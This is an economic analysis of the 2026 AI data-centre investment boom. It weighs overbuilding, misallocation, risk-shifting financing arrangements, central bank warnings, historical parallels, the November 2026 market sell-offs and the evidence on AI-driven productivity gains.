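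The test depends heavily on the return investors require. If it rises from 8% to 9%, the value of the shares falls from 25 to 20 times annual profits, a drop of a fifth without any bad news about AI. Working backwards from spending is also imprecise. Wachter and Wachter find that the investment data imply between 5 and 58 percentage points of extra GDP growth by 2030, a range consistent with most opinions about prices.

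In January Aldasoro and colleagues noted that share prices had run far ahead of debt-market pricing, which they saw as a sign of tension. But neither shareholders nor lenders need be wrong if AI makes both great success and failure more likely. Lenders receive at most the promised interest, while shareholders keep any profit above that, so shares can rise even as lenders become more nervous.

Overbuilding is easier to test, because it shows up in rents. The one-gigawatt campus costed earlier needs to earn $2.75 an hour per GPU if customers rent every hour and the equipment lasts five years. If rents fell well below that and chips stood idle, owners would have built too much. This was not happening in autumn 2026, when Microsoft was short of capacity and Anthropic was paying extra for computing at short notice. But the argument is mostly about campuses that will open in 2027 or later, and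 today's rents cannot show whether those will be needed.

Baker (2026), in *The Beginning of the End for the AI Bubble?*, suggests watching producer prices for computer products, which have risen at double-digit rates for a year and a half. Baker would treat a slowdown in these increases as a clear sign of weakening demand. But prices could also rise more slowly because new memory factories had opened, so rents and idle time are better evidence.

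Misallocation needs a comparison with other projects, and neither share prices nor rents provide one.

### Why the claims can come apart

Suppose investors value a company at $100 billion because they expect its data centres to earn $5 billion a year after all costs. Competition then forces it to cut prices, and it earns $3 billion a year. If investors still value it at 20 times earnings, its shares are worth $60 billion. Shareholders lose $40 billion, even though the data centres are as busy as before and customers pay $2 billion a year less for the same computing. The shares were overpriced, but the data centres may still have been a good investment for the country.

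Profitable data centres can also be a poor use of resources. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a campus that improves its chatbot and earns it an extra $1.8 billion a year. If $1.5 billion of that comes from customers who leave a rival's similar chatbot, the rival loses that amount and the country gains only $0.3 billion. The owner's return is 18%, but society's is 3%. A housing project that returned 6% to society would have been a better use of the money, even though nobody made a mistake or paid too much for a share.

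### Why sensible companies may build too much

Taking customers from rivals is the basis of the main economic argument that AI companies are overinvesting. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *The AI investment race*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), models the boom as a race with these features:

- A few winners take most of the market.
- Companies that commit money early gain a head start.
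- Companies pay for part of the spending with debt and by taking stakes in one another.
- AI hardware is specialised, so it fetches little if many owners have to sell at once.

A textbook contest, much simpler than Rungcharoenkitkul's model, shows why a race leads to high spending. Five companies compete for a market whose future profits are worth $1,000 billion, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If a company spends *x* billion and the other four together spend *Y* billion, then

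expected gain = 1,000 × x ÷ (x + Y) − x

Each company keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. If all five do this, each spends $160 billion. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, and that chance is worth $200 billion, so each expects to gain $40 billion after subtracting what it spent.

If all five spent only $80 billion, each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning and an expected gain of $120 billion. But any one of them could then raise its chance to one in three and its expected gain to $173 billion by spending $160 billion, so none can rely on the others to hold back. Each company acts sensibly, and together they spend twice as much as they would under a binding agreement to spend $80 billion each.

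Real data centres also do useful work, so the best amount of spending for society is well above zero. Rungcharoenkitkul estimates it by fitting the model to company accounts and disclosed deals. On a conservative baseline, companies invest about 1.5 times that amount. The ratio rises to about three if demand is less elastic, because customers then buy little extra computing when its price falls, and new capacity mainly takes revenue from existing capacity.

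Applying the ratio to Goldman Sachs' figure of $581 billion for American AI investment in 2026 gives a rough estimate of the excess. At a ratio of 1.5, the efficient amount would be about $387 billion and the excess $194 billion, or 0.6% of GDP. At a ratio of three, the excess would be $387 billion. The model was not built to judge a single year in one country, so these figures are only illustrations.

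In the model, larger booms end in deeper busts. The rush to commit early makes a bust more likely. Losses grow with debt because owners who cannot pay their lenders have to sell specialised hardware when few buyers want it. The boom can last only if the technology greatly improves productivity. One company's failure can also spread to others that hold its shares or depend on its payments, especially if a few companies dominate the industry.

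The 1.5 figure is a result of the model, not a count of idle capacity. It depends heavily on the assumption that a few companies will win most of the market. Cloud computing has not worked that way so far, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google all run large businesses that grew by 39% or more over the past year. The assumption fits AI models better, because customers can quickly switch to a stronger one. If AI benefits its users far more than they pay for it, companies have too little reason to build, which offsets some of the overbuilding caused by the race.

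A different kind of overbuilding could happen even if the technology works well. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* includes a scenario in which productivity stalls because demand is too weak to justify more capacity. The simulation has two kinds of household, which spend different shares of any extra income. If AI moves income from people who spend most of their pay to people who save most of theirs, companies may be able to produce more than households will buy.

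### Whether signed demand answers the argument

Defenders of the spending reply that companies are building for customers they already have. UBS's *Robust fundamentals justify higher AI capex* points to accelerating cloud revenue and strong balance sheets. J.P. Morgan tells investors that, unlike earlier infrastructure booms, this one relies mainly on companies' own cash. Free cash flow turned negative at most hyperscalers in 2026, which weakens the cash argument. The demand argument is stronger, since Alphabet alone had $567.7 billion of signed cloud contracts at the end of September.

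A signed contract protects the builder from some risk, because a landlord who builds after the tenant signs does not have to guess at demand. But the largest tenants, OpenAI and Anthropic, are themselves competing to lead in AI. They contract for as much computing as they think they need to beat their rivals, which can be more than their own customers will pay for. The contract shifts the risk of overbuilding from the cloud company to the AI developer, but the risk returns to the cloud company if the developer cannot pay.

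Sales to final customers are therefore better evidence than contracts. OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026). The shortfall could mean that demand for AI is weaker than companies expected, or that customers chose competitors such as Anthropic, whose revenue was already running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter. If customers chose competitors, the industry has enough customers, but OpenAI may have ordered too much computing.

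Some tenants have also withdrawn. Microsoft cancelled an agreement to rent computing power from Oracle, and it pulled out of a large British project, citing the power supply. Baker infers that Microsoft does not need the capacity. This inference is hard to reconcile with the shortage Microsoft reported in late October, although a company can be short of computing power this year and still doubt that it will need more in 2029.

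UBS also expects companies to see underinvesting as the bigger risk. Each company may be right about that, but it does not rebut Rungcharoenkitkul's argument, because companies in a race would think this way.

### How Hyperion moves risk away from Meta

Companies can also keep building for longer if other people carry some of the risk. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is the best-known example. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, puts the project at $27 billion, a little below the $30 billion published elsewhere. The arrangement works in four steps:

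1. Meta and Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, set up a joint venture to own the campus. Blue Owl owns 80% and Meta 20%.
2. The venture borrows from bond investors. The bonds carried an A+ rating, well inside the safer grades, and yielded 6.58%.
3. Meta agrees to rent the finished campus, and the venture uses the rent to pay the bondholders.
4. Meta's leases last four years at first, with options to extend, as it announced in October 2025. If Meta leaves within the first 16 years, it may owe the venture a payment, up to a limit, for the campus's loss of value.

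American accounting rules keep the venture's debt off Meta's balance sheet, and Meta does not record the leases until it starts using the buildings. But investors demanded a yield roughly 2.5 percentage points above the about 4% that ten-year Treasury bonds paid at the time, which is a large premium for bonds rated A+.

Suppose Meta leaves after four years, when the $27 billion campus is worth $15 billion to another tenant, and Meta's guarantee covers $8 billion of the $12 billion loss. The other $4 billion falls first on the venture's owners, then on the bondholders if the owners' stake does not cover it. If Meta had built the campus with its own money, its shareholders would have lost the whole $12 billion. Meta pays for that protection through the rent, which has to cover the higher yield.

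Central banks have begun adding up such promises, but their totals differ because they count different things. The Federal Reserve's figures come from Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (2026), and the Bank of England's come from EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

| Central bank | Companies | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
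| European Central Bank | Eight, including Nvidia, Oracle and Anthropic | Commitments off the balance sheet, mid-2026 | Over $4 trillion |
| Federal Reserve | Seven, without Anthropic | Signed leases that have not started | Over $1 trillion |
| Federal Reserve | Same seven | Take-or-pay contracts and guarantees of asset values | Over $2 trillion |
| Bank of England | Hyperscalers | Debt already issued, plus leases, purchases, guarantees and backup loans | Slightly over $4 trillion |

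A take-or-pay contract obliges the buyer to pay whether or not it uses the goods. The Federal Reserve warns that the sums committed under these contracts are not directly comparable with debt, partly because they are not discounted for the time until payment. At 5% interest, $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 today. The buyer also receives chips, power or buildings in return.

The European figure counts some demand more than once too. It includes both Anthropic's promise to pay Google for computing and Alphabet's promises to buy the equipment that will supply it. The total therefore exaggerates what the group could lose to outsiders. But it is a fair guide to how closely the companies depend on one another, because Alphabet would still owe its suppliers if Anthropic could not pay.

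Many of the final lenders are outside the banking system. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private debt funds hold the riskier parts of developers' debt, according to the Federal Reserve. The largest American banks also have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data centre developers, private lenders and utilities. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, has warned that sell-offs can get worse when investors do not know who holds the risk.

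### Suppliers that fund their customers

Chipmakers also take on risk to keep orders coming. In the simplest arrangement, a chipmaker buys $10 billion of an AI developer's shares and the developer spends the money on its chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales but gains no cash overall, because in effect it has swapped chips for shares. The shares may be an excellent investment if the developer succeeds, but if it fails, the chipmaker has to write them off after already reporting the profit on the chips.

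Chipmakers often guarantee lenders that GPUs used as security for a loan will keep a minimum value, according to a summary of the Federal Reserve's November report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. For example, a small cloud company might borrow $8 billion to buy chips, with the manufacturer guaranteeing that they will be worth at least $3 billion after four years. If demand for AI collapses and the chips are worth $1 billion, the manufacturer owes $2 billion just as its own sales are falling. During the boom, its balance sheet would show little sign of this risk.

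Telecoms equipment makers also financed their customers in the late 1990s. Lucent had committed about $8 billion to this by 2000, and one of the customers, Winstar, went bankrupt the following year. Customer financing makes sales a poor measure of demand, because some buyers would not have bought with their own money. It does not prove that a boom is false, since car makers routinely lend to their customers. Croucher reports that Nvidia has said it will now be "disciplined and selective" about such support.

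### The European Central Bank's warning

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, warns that AI companies' share prices depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" and that circular financing, in which money returns to the company that paid it out, makes it hard to judge real demand. An accompanying analysis compares the boom with the dotcom and subprime bubbles. The similarities it lists are hidden obligations, circular financing, credit ratings that investors may not believe, loans that outlast the assets they pay for, and heavy borrowing outside banks.

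The bonds that hyperscalers have sold this year mature in 16.5 years on average. A company that buys servers with such a bond will write them off after about six years but still owe the full principal for another decade. It can repay that debt only from other income or from what newer servers earn.

The comparison with hidden debts in 2007 is weaker. Citigroup then had to take back $49 billion of assets from its off-balance-sheet vehicles, which depended on short-term loans that lenders could refuse to renew within weeks. Hyperion's bondholders cannot ask for their money back early. In the ECB's bad case, if earnings disappoint, the debt would therefore appear only gradually on hyperscalers' balance sheets, and their credit ratings would suffer.

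The ECB also finds that hyperscalers' earnings have so far broadly kept pace with expectations, which is the main evidence against a bubble in their shares. But most of the capacity they have promised to pay for has not opened, so its costs and revenue do not yet show up in their profits. Croucher adds, from the same analysis, that even if AI transforms the economy, the boom could still end in wasted capital and losses for lenders.

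The ECB sees the wave of companies selling shares to the public for the first time as another possible sign of excess, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026). Owners have good reason to sell when prices are high, but AI companies also need money to build, so the wave alone is weak evidence that prices are too high.

### What earlier booms left behind

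Rungcharoenkitkul compares the AI boom with the American canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s and the dotcom boom, according to Central Banking's *Race for investment could turn AI boom into bust*. In all three earlier booms, investors were right that the technology mattered, but many still lost money. The table adds the American housing boom of the 2000s for contrast, because it involved no new technology. Its shares of GDP are approximate and cover different categories.

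| Boom | Spending as a share of GDP | Who lost | Who gained later |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | About 7% in 1847 | Shareholders, as railway shares fell by about two thirds | Passengers, shippers and towns on the lines |
| American telecoms, late 1990s | A little over 1% in 2000, telecoms companies only | Shareholders, lenders and equipment makers | Internet companies and their users |
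| American housing, 2000s | 6.7% at the peak, about two points above normal | Homeowners, lenders, then workers everywhere | Some later buyers, at lower prices |
| American AI, 2026 | 1.3% to 1.8% above trend | Not yet known | Not yet known |

AI investment is still far smaller, relative to the economy, than railway investment was. How it compares with the 1990s telecoms boom depends on what counts as telecoms. The Federal Reserve says AI investment may soon overtake the pace of the 1990s telecoms cycle, and on the narrow count in the table it already has. On the broadest count, technology investment rose more in the 1990s than AI investment had by mid-2025.

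Telecoms is the closest parallel. According to Croucher, a 2003 Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond study by Couper, Hejkal and Wolman traced how the industry's capital spending soared and then gave way to a flood of bankruptcies. A later article from the same bank notes that demand eventually caught up with the networks. Global Crossing, an undersea cable company, went bankrupt in 2002, and a Singaporean company later bought most of it for $250 million. The new owners of such networks had paid little for them and could charge less, and the people who gained were mostly not the original investors.

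The damage from a bust depends on how people borrowed as well as on what they built. The houses built before the housing crash remained useful, but families and banks had borrowed heavily against them, so falling prices caused a deep recession. Dotcom shareholders also lost heavily, but they had mostly used their own money, and the recession of 2001 was mild. Central banks therefore worry more about the shift from cash to debt in funding AI than about high share prices.

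An AI bust would leave behind less than a telecoms or railway bust, and the size of the gap depends on how long demand takes to recover. The table shows the value that would remain if demand took five or ten years to catch up with capacity and every asset lost value evenly over its life. The lives used for fibre (25 years) and for railway earthworks and track (50 years) are illustrative.

| Asset | Life | Value left after 5 years | Value left after 10 years |
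|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing equipment | 6 years | 17% | 0% |
| AI building and power supply | 25 years | 80% | 60% |
| Whole AI campus | | 37% | 19% |
| Fibre-optic cable | 25 years | 80% | 60% |
| Railway earthworks and track | 50 years | 90% | 80% |
| House | 80 years | 94% | 88% |

After a decade, the investment in an AI campus would have lost four fifths of its value, compared with two fifths for fibre. This estimate is slightly too pessimistic about AI relative to fibre, because telecoms companies also bought short-lived switches and some chips work for longer than six years. But it assumes that owners can adapt the buildings to newer racks.

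Someone who bought a bankrupt company's chips for very little would have few costs beyond electricity, and could rent them out for far less than $2.75 an hour. Researchers and small companies could still benefit for the few years until the chips became too inefficient to run. A bust would also leave behind assets not in the table, such as trained AI models, software, grid connections and new memory factories.

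Because servers have short lives, a glut of them clears quickly. If companies stopped buying them, a third of the existing stock would reach the end of its six-year life within two years, and more if the chips were older. After the American housing boom, builders had to wait years for the population to grow enough to fill the surplus homes. Investment in servers could recover sooner, but it could also fall more steeply, because companies can postpone nearly all of their purchases at once.

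### The sell-offs of November 2026

| Date | Market move | News at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November | S&P 500 −4.4%, Nasdaq −5.5% | Midterm voters had backed limits on data centres |
| Week to 20 November | Nasdaq −10% | Anthropic's share listing, turmoil at Nvidia, interest rate worries |
| Week to 27 November | Best week for the market in over a year | Nvidia's chief executive returned, bargain hunting |
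| 4 December | S&P 500 −1.5%, Nasdaq −2.4% | OpenAI's revenue shortfall, more trouble at Nvidia |

On 5 November, two days after the elections, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had its biggest one-day fall since April 2025. The chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices lost 17.3% and Nvidia 9.3%, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet lost between 2% and 4%. Prices soon recovered much of the loss, and CoreWeave rose by 24.7% in a single day (Choe 2026, *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%*).

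The second fall was larger. The Nasdaq fell 10%, its steepest weekly drop since 2020, and its member companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value. Nvidia fell 23% that week, even though its quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year.

The market then had its strongest week in more than a year (Troise, *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*, 2026). Even so, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were heading for their worst November since 2008 (Reuters, *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week*, 2026). The narrower Nasdaq 100 ended the month down 4.6% but was still up more than 7% for the year (APA, *Wall Street setzt Erholung fort*, 2026).

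On 4 December the news about OpenAI sent AI shares down again. The Nasdaq closed at 24,187, about 12% below its October record. After a month of sharp swings, it was within 1% of its 5 November close, roughly where the first sell-off had left it. Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) noted that more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell that afternoon. Investors were valuing AI companies less highly, while weak jobs figures were lowering bond yields, which helped housebuilders' shares.

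Smaller cloud companies suffered far more than hyperscalers in the week of the elections. Baker compares their share prices:

| Company | Change in the week to 6 November |
|---|---|
| Nebius (smaller cloud) | −16.0% |
| CoreWeave (smaller cloud) | −15.4% |
| Iren (smaller cloud) | −9.7% |
| Oracle | −11.2% |
| Meta | −0.8% |
| Microsoft | +1.7% |
| Alphabet | +2.1% |
| Amazon | +7.9% |

Baker's explanation is that voters' hostility will make data centres harder and more expensive to build. This hurts smaller cloud companies, which do little else. The hyperscalers have other, very profitable businesses, and their investors may be pleased if something stops the companies from borrowing to build unprofitable data centres. This fits the contest model well, since in the example with five companies, limiting every company to $80 billion would triple each one's expected gain.

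Debt could produce much of the same gap even if investors made no such judgement. If a company has $100 of data centres and owes $75, a 4% fall in the data centres' value wipes out 16% of what its shareholders own, compared with 4% at a company without debt. Hyperscalers fell by 2% to 4% on 5 November, and their gains for the week came on other days, so investors were not clearly pleased. Oracle's fall fits both explanations, since it has large debts and no other business big enough to support them. Some of its bonds yield more than 8.7%, well into the range of risky debt.

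These falls are weak evidence about overbuilding. The first followed a political event that may limit supply, which would raise the rents of existing data centres. The second coincided with a scandal at one company, a huge share listing and high interest rates, and Dan Ives, a technology analyst quoted by Croucher, called it a panic. The fall of 4 December is more informative because it followed news about what customers pay, but Nvidia's shares were also affected by a late quarterly filing and senators' questions about chips that had reached China.

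Share prices affect data centre construction mainly by changing how much companies pay to raise money. No large cut in spending plans is publicly known yet, and a hyperscaler such as Amazon can keep building through a bad month in the stock market. CoreWeave and its rivals have to keep selling shares or borrowing. The Bank of England reports that lower-rated AI borrowers already pay higher interest relative to safe bonds, though it finds little effect on wider markets. If investors stay wary, the smaller companies will probably stop building first.

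## Whether productivity has risen

AI companies' revenue understates AI's value when customers keep part of the gain. If an insurer pays $1 million a year for AI tools that do $3 million of clerical work, AI companies record only the $1 million. The other $2 million goes to the insurer's shareholders, or to its policyholders if competition lowers premiums. National productivity figures should include both amounts, provided the clerks find other work.

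The two main measures of productivity are labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, and total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. TFP therefore excludes the effect of giving each worker more equipment. If data centres earned just enough to repay their owners, labour productivity would rise but TFP would not. Gains that users keep should appear in TFP. Neither measure covers benefits outside GDP, such as the time a family saves on its tax return.

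### The gain that would cover the cost

The campus calculation can be repeated for the whole country:

stock of AI equipment = yearly investment ÷ rate of wear

gain needed = stock × (rate of wear + required return)

Suppose AI investment stays at 2% of GDP, the equipment loses 20% of its value a year, and investors want an 8% annual return. The stock of equipment grows until its yearly loss of value equals yearly purchases, which happens when it is worth 10% of GDP. It must then add 2.8% of GDP to output each year, 2% to replace worn-out equipment and 0.8% to pay investors. That is about $920 billion at 2026 prices.

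GDP must be 2.8% higher every year than it would have been without AI, but it does not have to grow 2.8 points faster each year. Starting from nothing, the gain needed would be 1.4% after three years, 1.9% after five and 2.5% after ten, or about a quarter of a point of extra growth a year over the decade.

The calculation simplifies a good deal:

- It treats GDP as constant. If GDP grew by 5% a year in current dollars, the stock would settle at 8% of GDP and the gain needed would be 2.2%.
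- It uses one rate of wear for chips and buildings. The model campus loses about 15% of its cost a year if its computers last five years and 24% if they last three. The rate matters less here than it does for one campus, because faster wear also leaves a smaller stock to fund. At 15% the gain needed is 3.1%, and at 25% it is 2.6%.
- It leaves out electricity, staff and what customers spend on adapting their work to AI, all of which raise the bar.

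The gain needed depends most on the amount of investment. Each 1% of GDP invested every year requires a gain of 1.4%. If investment settled at the 2.8% of GDP that Goldman Sachs forecasts for 2028, the gain needed would be 3.9%. At Van Nieuwerburgh's 3.63%, it would be 5.1%.

The same method gives an estimate of how much AI should have added to GDP by now. Goldman's figures imply that about $1.3 trillion of AI investment was in place worldwide during 2026. If the US accounted for 57% of it, as it does of this year's spending, the US stock was about 2.3% of US GDP and needed to add 0.6% to GDP. Spread over the period since early 2023, that is a little under 0.2 percentage points of growth a year, too small to pick out of the official statistics.

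### The official figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, puts growth in American labour productivity at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the highest since 2020. Over the past year productivity grew by 2.4%. It has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2% since 1947. Growth has therefore returned to about its long-run average after a poor decade.

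Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, compares the recent years with the technology boom of the 1990s.

| Period | Labour productivity, growth per year | TFP, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

Labour productivity growth has recovered about half of what it lost after 2004, while total factor productivity growth has barely recovered. Baker's forecast of slightly over 2% productivity growth was too low for the quarter, but he was right that growth remains well below its 1990s pace.

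One reason not to credit AI yet is that the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises its productivity figures heavily. It first put third-quarter growth at 3.6%, then raised it after GDP was revised up. It also raised growth over the year from 2.1%, the figure in its *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, to 2.4%. That 0.3-point revision is larger than the yearly gain AI would have needed to cover its cost so far. In March 2026 the bureau put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2%. It now describes 4.9% as the highest since 2020, so it must have since cut the 2025 figure.

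The state of the economy also affects productivity. In the third quarter output grew while hours worked did not change, and Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, reports that employers added only 63,000 jobs a month. Employers who are reluctant to hire can get more work out of the staff and machines they have, but only for a while. The average since 2019 also includes the pandemic, when low-paid workers lost their jobs first and average output per hour jumped. EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity* calls that swing probably mostly spurious.

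Growth in capital per worker accounts for much of the rest. Li finds that extra capital and more intense use of it have added a combined 1.3 points a year to labour productivity since 2023, nearly double their earlier contribution. TFP added 0.7, and changes in the skills and experience of the workforce added the remaining 0.5 or so. Data centres are part of the extra capital, but this doesn't show that they are useful, because the method assumes that new equipment earns a normal return and counts any shortfall as lower TFP.

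If AI had caused the pickup in productivity growth, the pickup should have started when people began using AI, and in the industries that use it most. Carollo, Crane and colleagues find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that most of the pickup came before generative AI spread, though they did most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter. Li finds that, among industries that use AI heavily, professional services have contributed more to productivity growth than before the pandemic, but information, finance and education have not.

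The evidence on the information industry, which includes software, is mixed. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that the industry's productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. The Minneapolis Fed, using a rougher measure of output per worker up to 2025, found a jump in 2023, then four quarters of decline, then a rise within the normal range. The industry is about 6% of GDP, so even if its productivity grew five percentage points a year faster, national productivity growth would rise by only 0.3 points. A Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, links AI to higher productivity across industries, but the result weakens under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

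Workers have received little of the gain so far. Hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation over the year, less than a third as fast as productivity, and labour's share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

### What AI has done for software developers

Software is the best place to look for large gains, because programmers took up AI early and their tools record what they do. Fruits and Stout's *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) reports that most estimates of time saved on single tasks across many kinds of work run from 15% to 50%. But a randomised trial in 2025 found that experienced developers took 19% longer with AI. The newest studies follow, over months or years, people who use much better tools than those in that trial.

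*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief had told them to double, within a year, the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each of them completed. The researchers compared each developer before and after starting to use AI, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed to account for company-wide trends.

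Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising with experience, but it roughly doubled only in the tenth month. After allowing for company-wide trends, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output by about 50%, but the exact figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase, and the share of changes the company had to undo did not rise. However, each reviewer's workload doubled, and reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. He and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound because the company paid for unlimited AI use and encouraged it. Developers also knew that managers were counting pull requests.

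In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed software development from writing code to releasing a finished product. They matched more than 100,000 developers who use the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers from a year earlier, who did not yet have the same kind of AI tools.

| Output per developer with all current AI tools | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
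| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

New apps also became more common in three of four large app stores, but total use of new apps did not rise in any of them. The study cannot show whether the extra apps are poor or people have yet to find them. It also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which is a large part of the industry.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop from 180% to 30% to the work that people still do. Suppose a product takes 100 hours to finish, and a third of that time goes to writing code. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, the total falls to about 79 hours, so output rises by 27%. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, output would rise by only 50%, because testing, reviewing and deciding what to build would still take 67 hours.

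An estimate based on earlier tools is much smaller. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) examined 30 million commits by 160,097 developers and found that AI wrote 29% of new Python code in the United States but raised output by only 3.6%. The estimates differ partly because the 3.6% is an average over all developers, including those who hardly use AI.

### What companies report

Outside software, the best evidence comes from company surveys. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at typical American firms and found that AI use is widespread but shallow. Executives said it had raised productivity and expected larger gains, especially in finance and highly skilled services. The measured gains were smaller than the executives perceived, and most came from new products and extra demand rather than lower costs. In a column for the Japanese research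 institute RIETI, the same team adds that most users rent AI from suppliers instead of investing much themselves, and that the net effect on jobs is small.

Other reviews in early 2026 reached similar conclusions. In a February speech, Barr (Federal Reserve, 2026) cited a McKinsey finding that most businesses using AI were still experimenting, and noted that some had given up. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, wrote in *The AI Moment?* that even firms that find AI useful see little evidence of transformative gains. Both predate much of this year's improvement in AI agents.

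The evidence is weak for a stronger figure that critics often quote, that 95% of companies' AI projects earn nothing. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 managers at conferences and read public accounts of about 300 projects. None of these is a random sample. The report counted a project as a success only if it had a measurable effect on profit soon after the trial, so a tool that saved each employee an hour a week would usually count as a failure.

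The 5% success rate was also a share of all the organisations, including many that had never tried the tools. About 20% had run a trial of a specialised AI system and 5% had put one into regular use, so about one trial in four succeeded, which is not obviously a bad rate for new business software. The project behind the report was also developing its own technology for AI agents, and presented it as part of the remedy.

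### Forecasts, small and large

The best-known small forecast comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. Wells quotes his 2024 view that it is "difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" from AI. He used a short formula:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI does profitably × cost saved on those tasks

Acemoglu took about 20% of tasks as open to AI, and assumed that companies would find it worthwhile to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision. Experiments with early chatbots suggested a saving of 27% in labour costs, which is about 14% of total costs because labour makes up a little over half of them. The productivity gain is therefore 4.6% × 14%, or about 0.7% over ten years, a quarter of what the build-out needs by then.

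These inputs are out of date, and newer evidence changes them in different directions. A 30% rise in finished software means each product takes 23% less labour, slightly less than Acemoglu assumed. The share of tasks has probably grown by much more. Carollo and colleagues cite evidence that models can complete increasingly long software tasks, and that better methods make them about three times as efficient each year. The table applies the formula to different inputs, including a 40% share that is illustrative rather than measured.

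| Inputs | Share of tasks | Labour cost saved | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 4.6% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Every task Acemoglu counted as open to AI, with the saving on finished software | 20% | 23% | 2.5% |
| Twice as many tasks, same saving | 40% | 23% | 4.9% |
| Twice as many tasks, with the saving on coding alone | 40% | 64% | 14% |

The second and third rows are the most reasonable for 2026, and the second only just covers the cost of the build-out. Software development is the most advanced use of AI, so its saving overstates what other work would gain. The last row applies only if reviewing and testing stop slowing developers down, which has not happened.

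Larger forecasts mostly use the same reasoning with higher inputs. In 2024 Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own figures into Acemoglu's formula and got a middle estimate of 0.68 points a year, within a range of 0.07 to 1.24. In 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast about 1.5 points a year for ten years, assuming AI could take over about a quarter of work and most displaced workers would find new jobs. Aldasoro and colleagues put the median of recent forecasts at about 0.5 points of TFP growth a year, or 5% after a decade. That is twice what the build-out needs if spending is 2% of GDP, and about what it would need at Van Nieuwerburgh's 3.63%.

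This comparison is a little unfair to AI, because a gain in total factor productivity should come on top of what the new equipment earns. But many of the forecasts start from time saved in experiments and do not subtract the cost of computing.

The formula also leaves out faster research, which could be AI's most important effect. Saving costs on existing tasks raises output once, while faster discovery could raise growth year after year. According to Liberty Street Economics, this is why some estimates go far beyond a few points of GDP in a decade. Carollo and colleagues think AI already appears to be speeding up research, and cite the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics and the use of AI coding tools in AI research itself. The small forecasts and the very large ones differ mainly on how quickly such discoveries become products that people buy.

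### The delay argument

Optimists say the figures are weak because gains from a new technology arrive late. In a 2021 paper, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern a "productivity J-curve", because measured productivity dips before it rises. Companies that adopt a major technology have to retrain staff, reorganise work and clean up their data. This is a kind of investment, but statisticians mostly record it as a running cost.

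Suppose a company has 100 workers who produce $10 million of goods a year. It moves five of them to redesigning its work around AI, and output falls to $9.5 million. Measured productivity drops by 5%, although the five workers are building something valuable. Three years later all 100 are back at their usual work and produce $11 million. Productivity appears to have risen by 16% since the drop, but the true gain from the original level is 10%.

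History gives the argument some support. Alisdair McKay of the Minneapolis Fed notes that electricity and computers took decades to change how companies worked. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that the economy is in a period of fast productivity growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the estimate was 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on TFP. With data only up to 1997, the estimates were also inconclusive, although a boom was under way, and the one based on labour productivity was again higher. But a single earlier boom does not show how often similar estimates appear without a boom.

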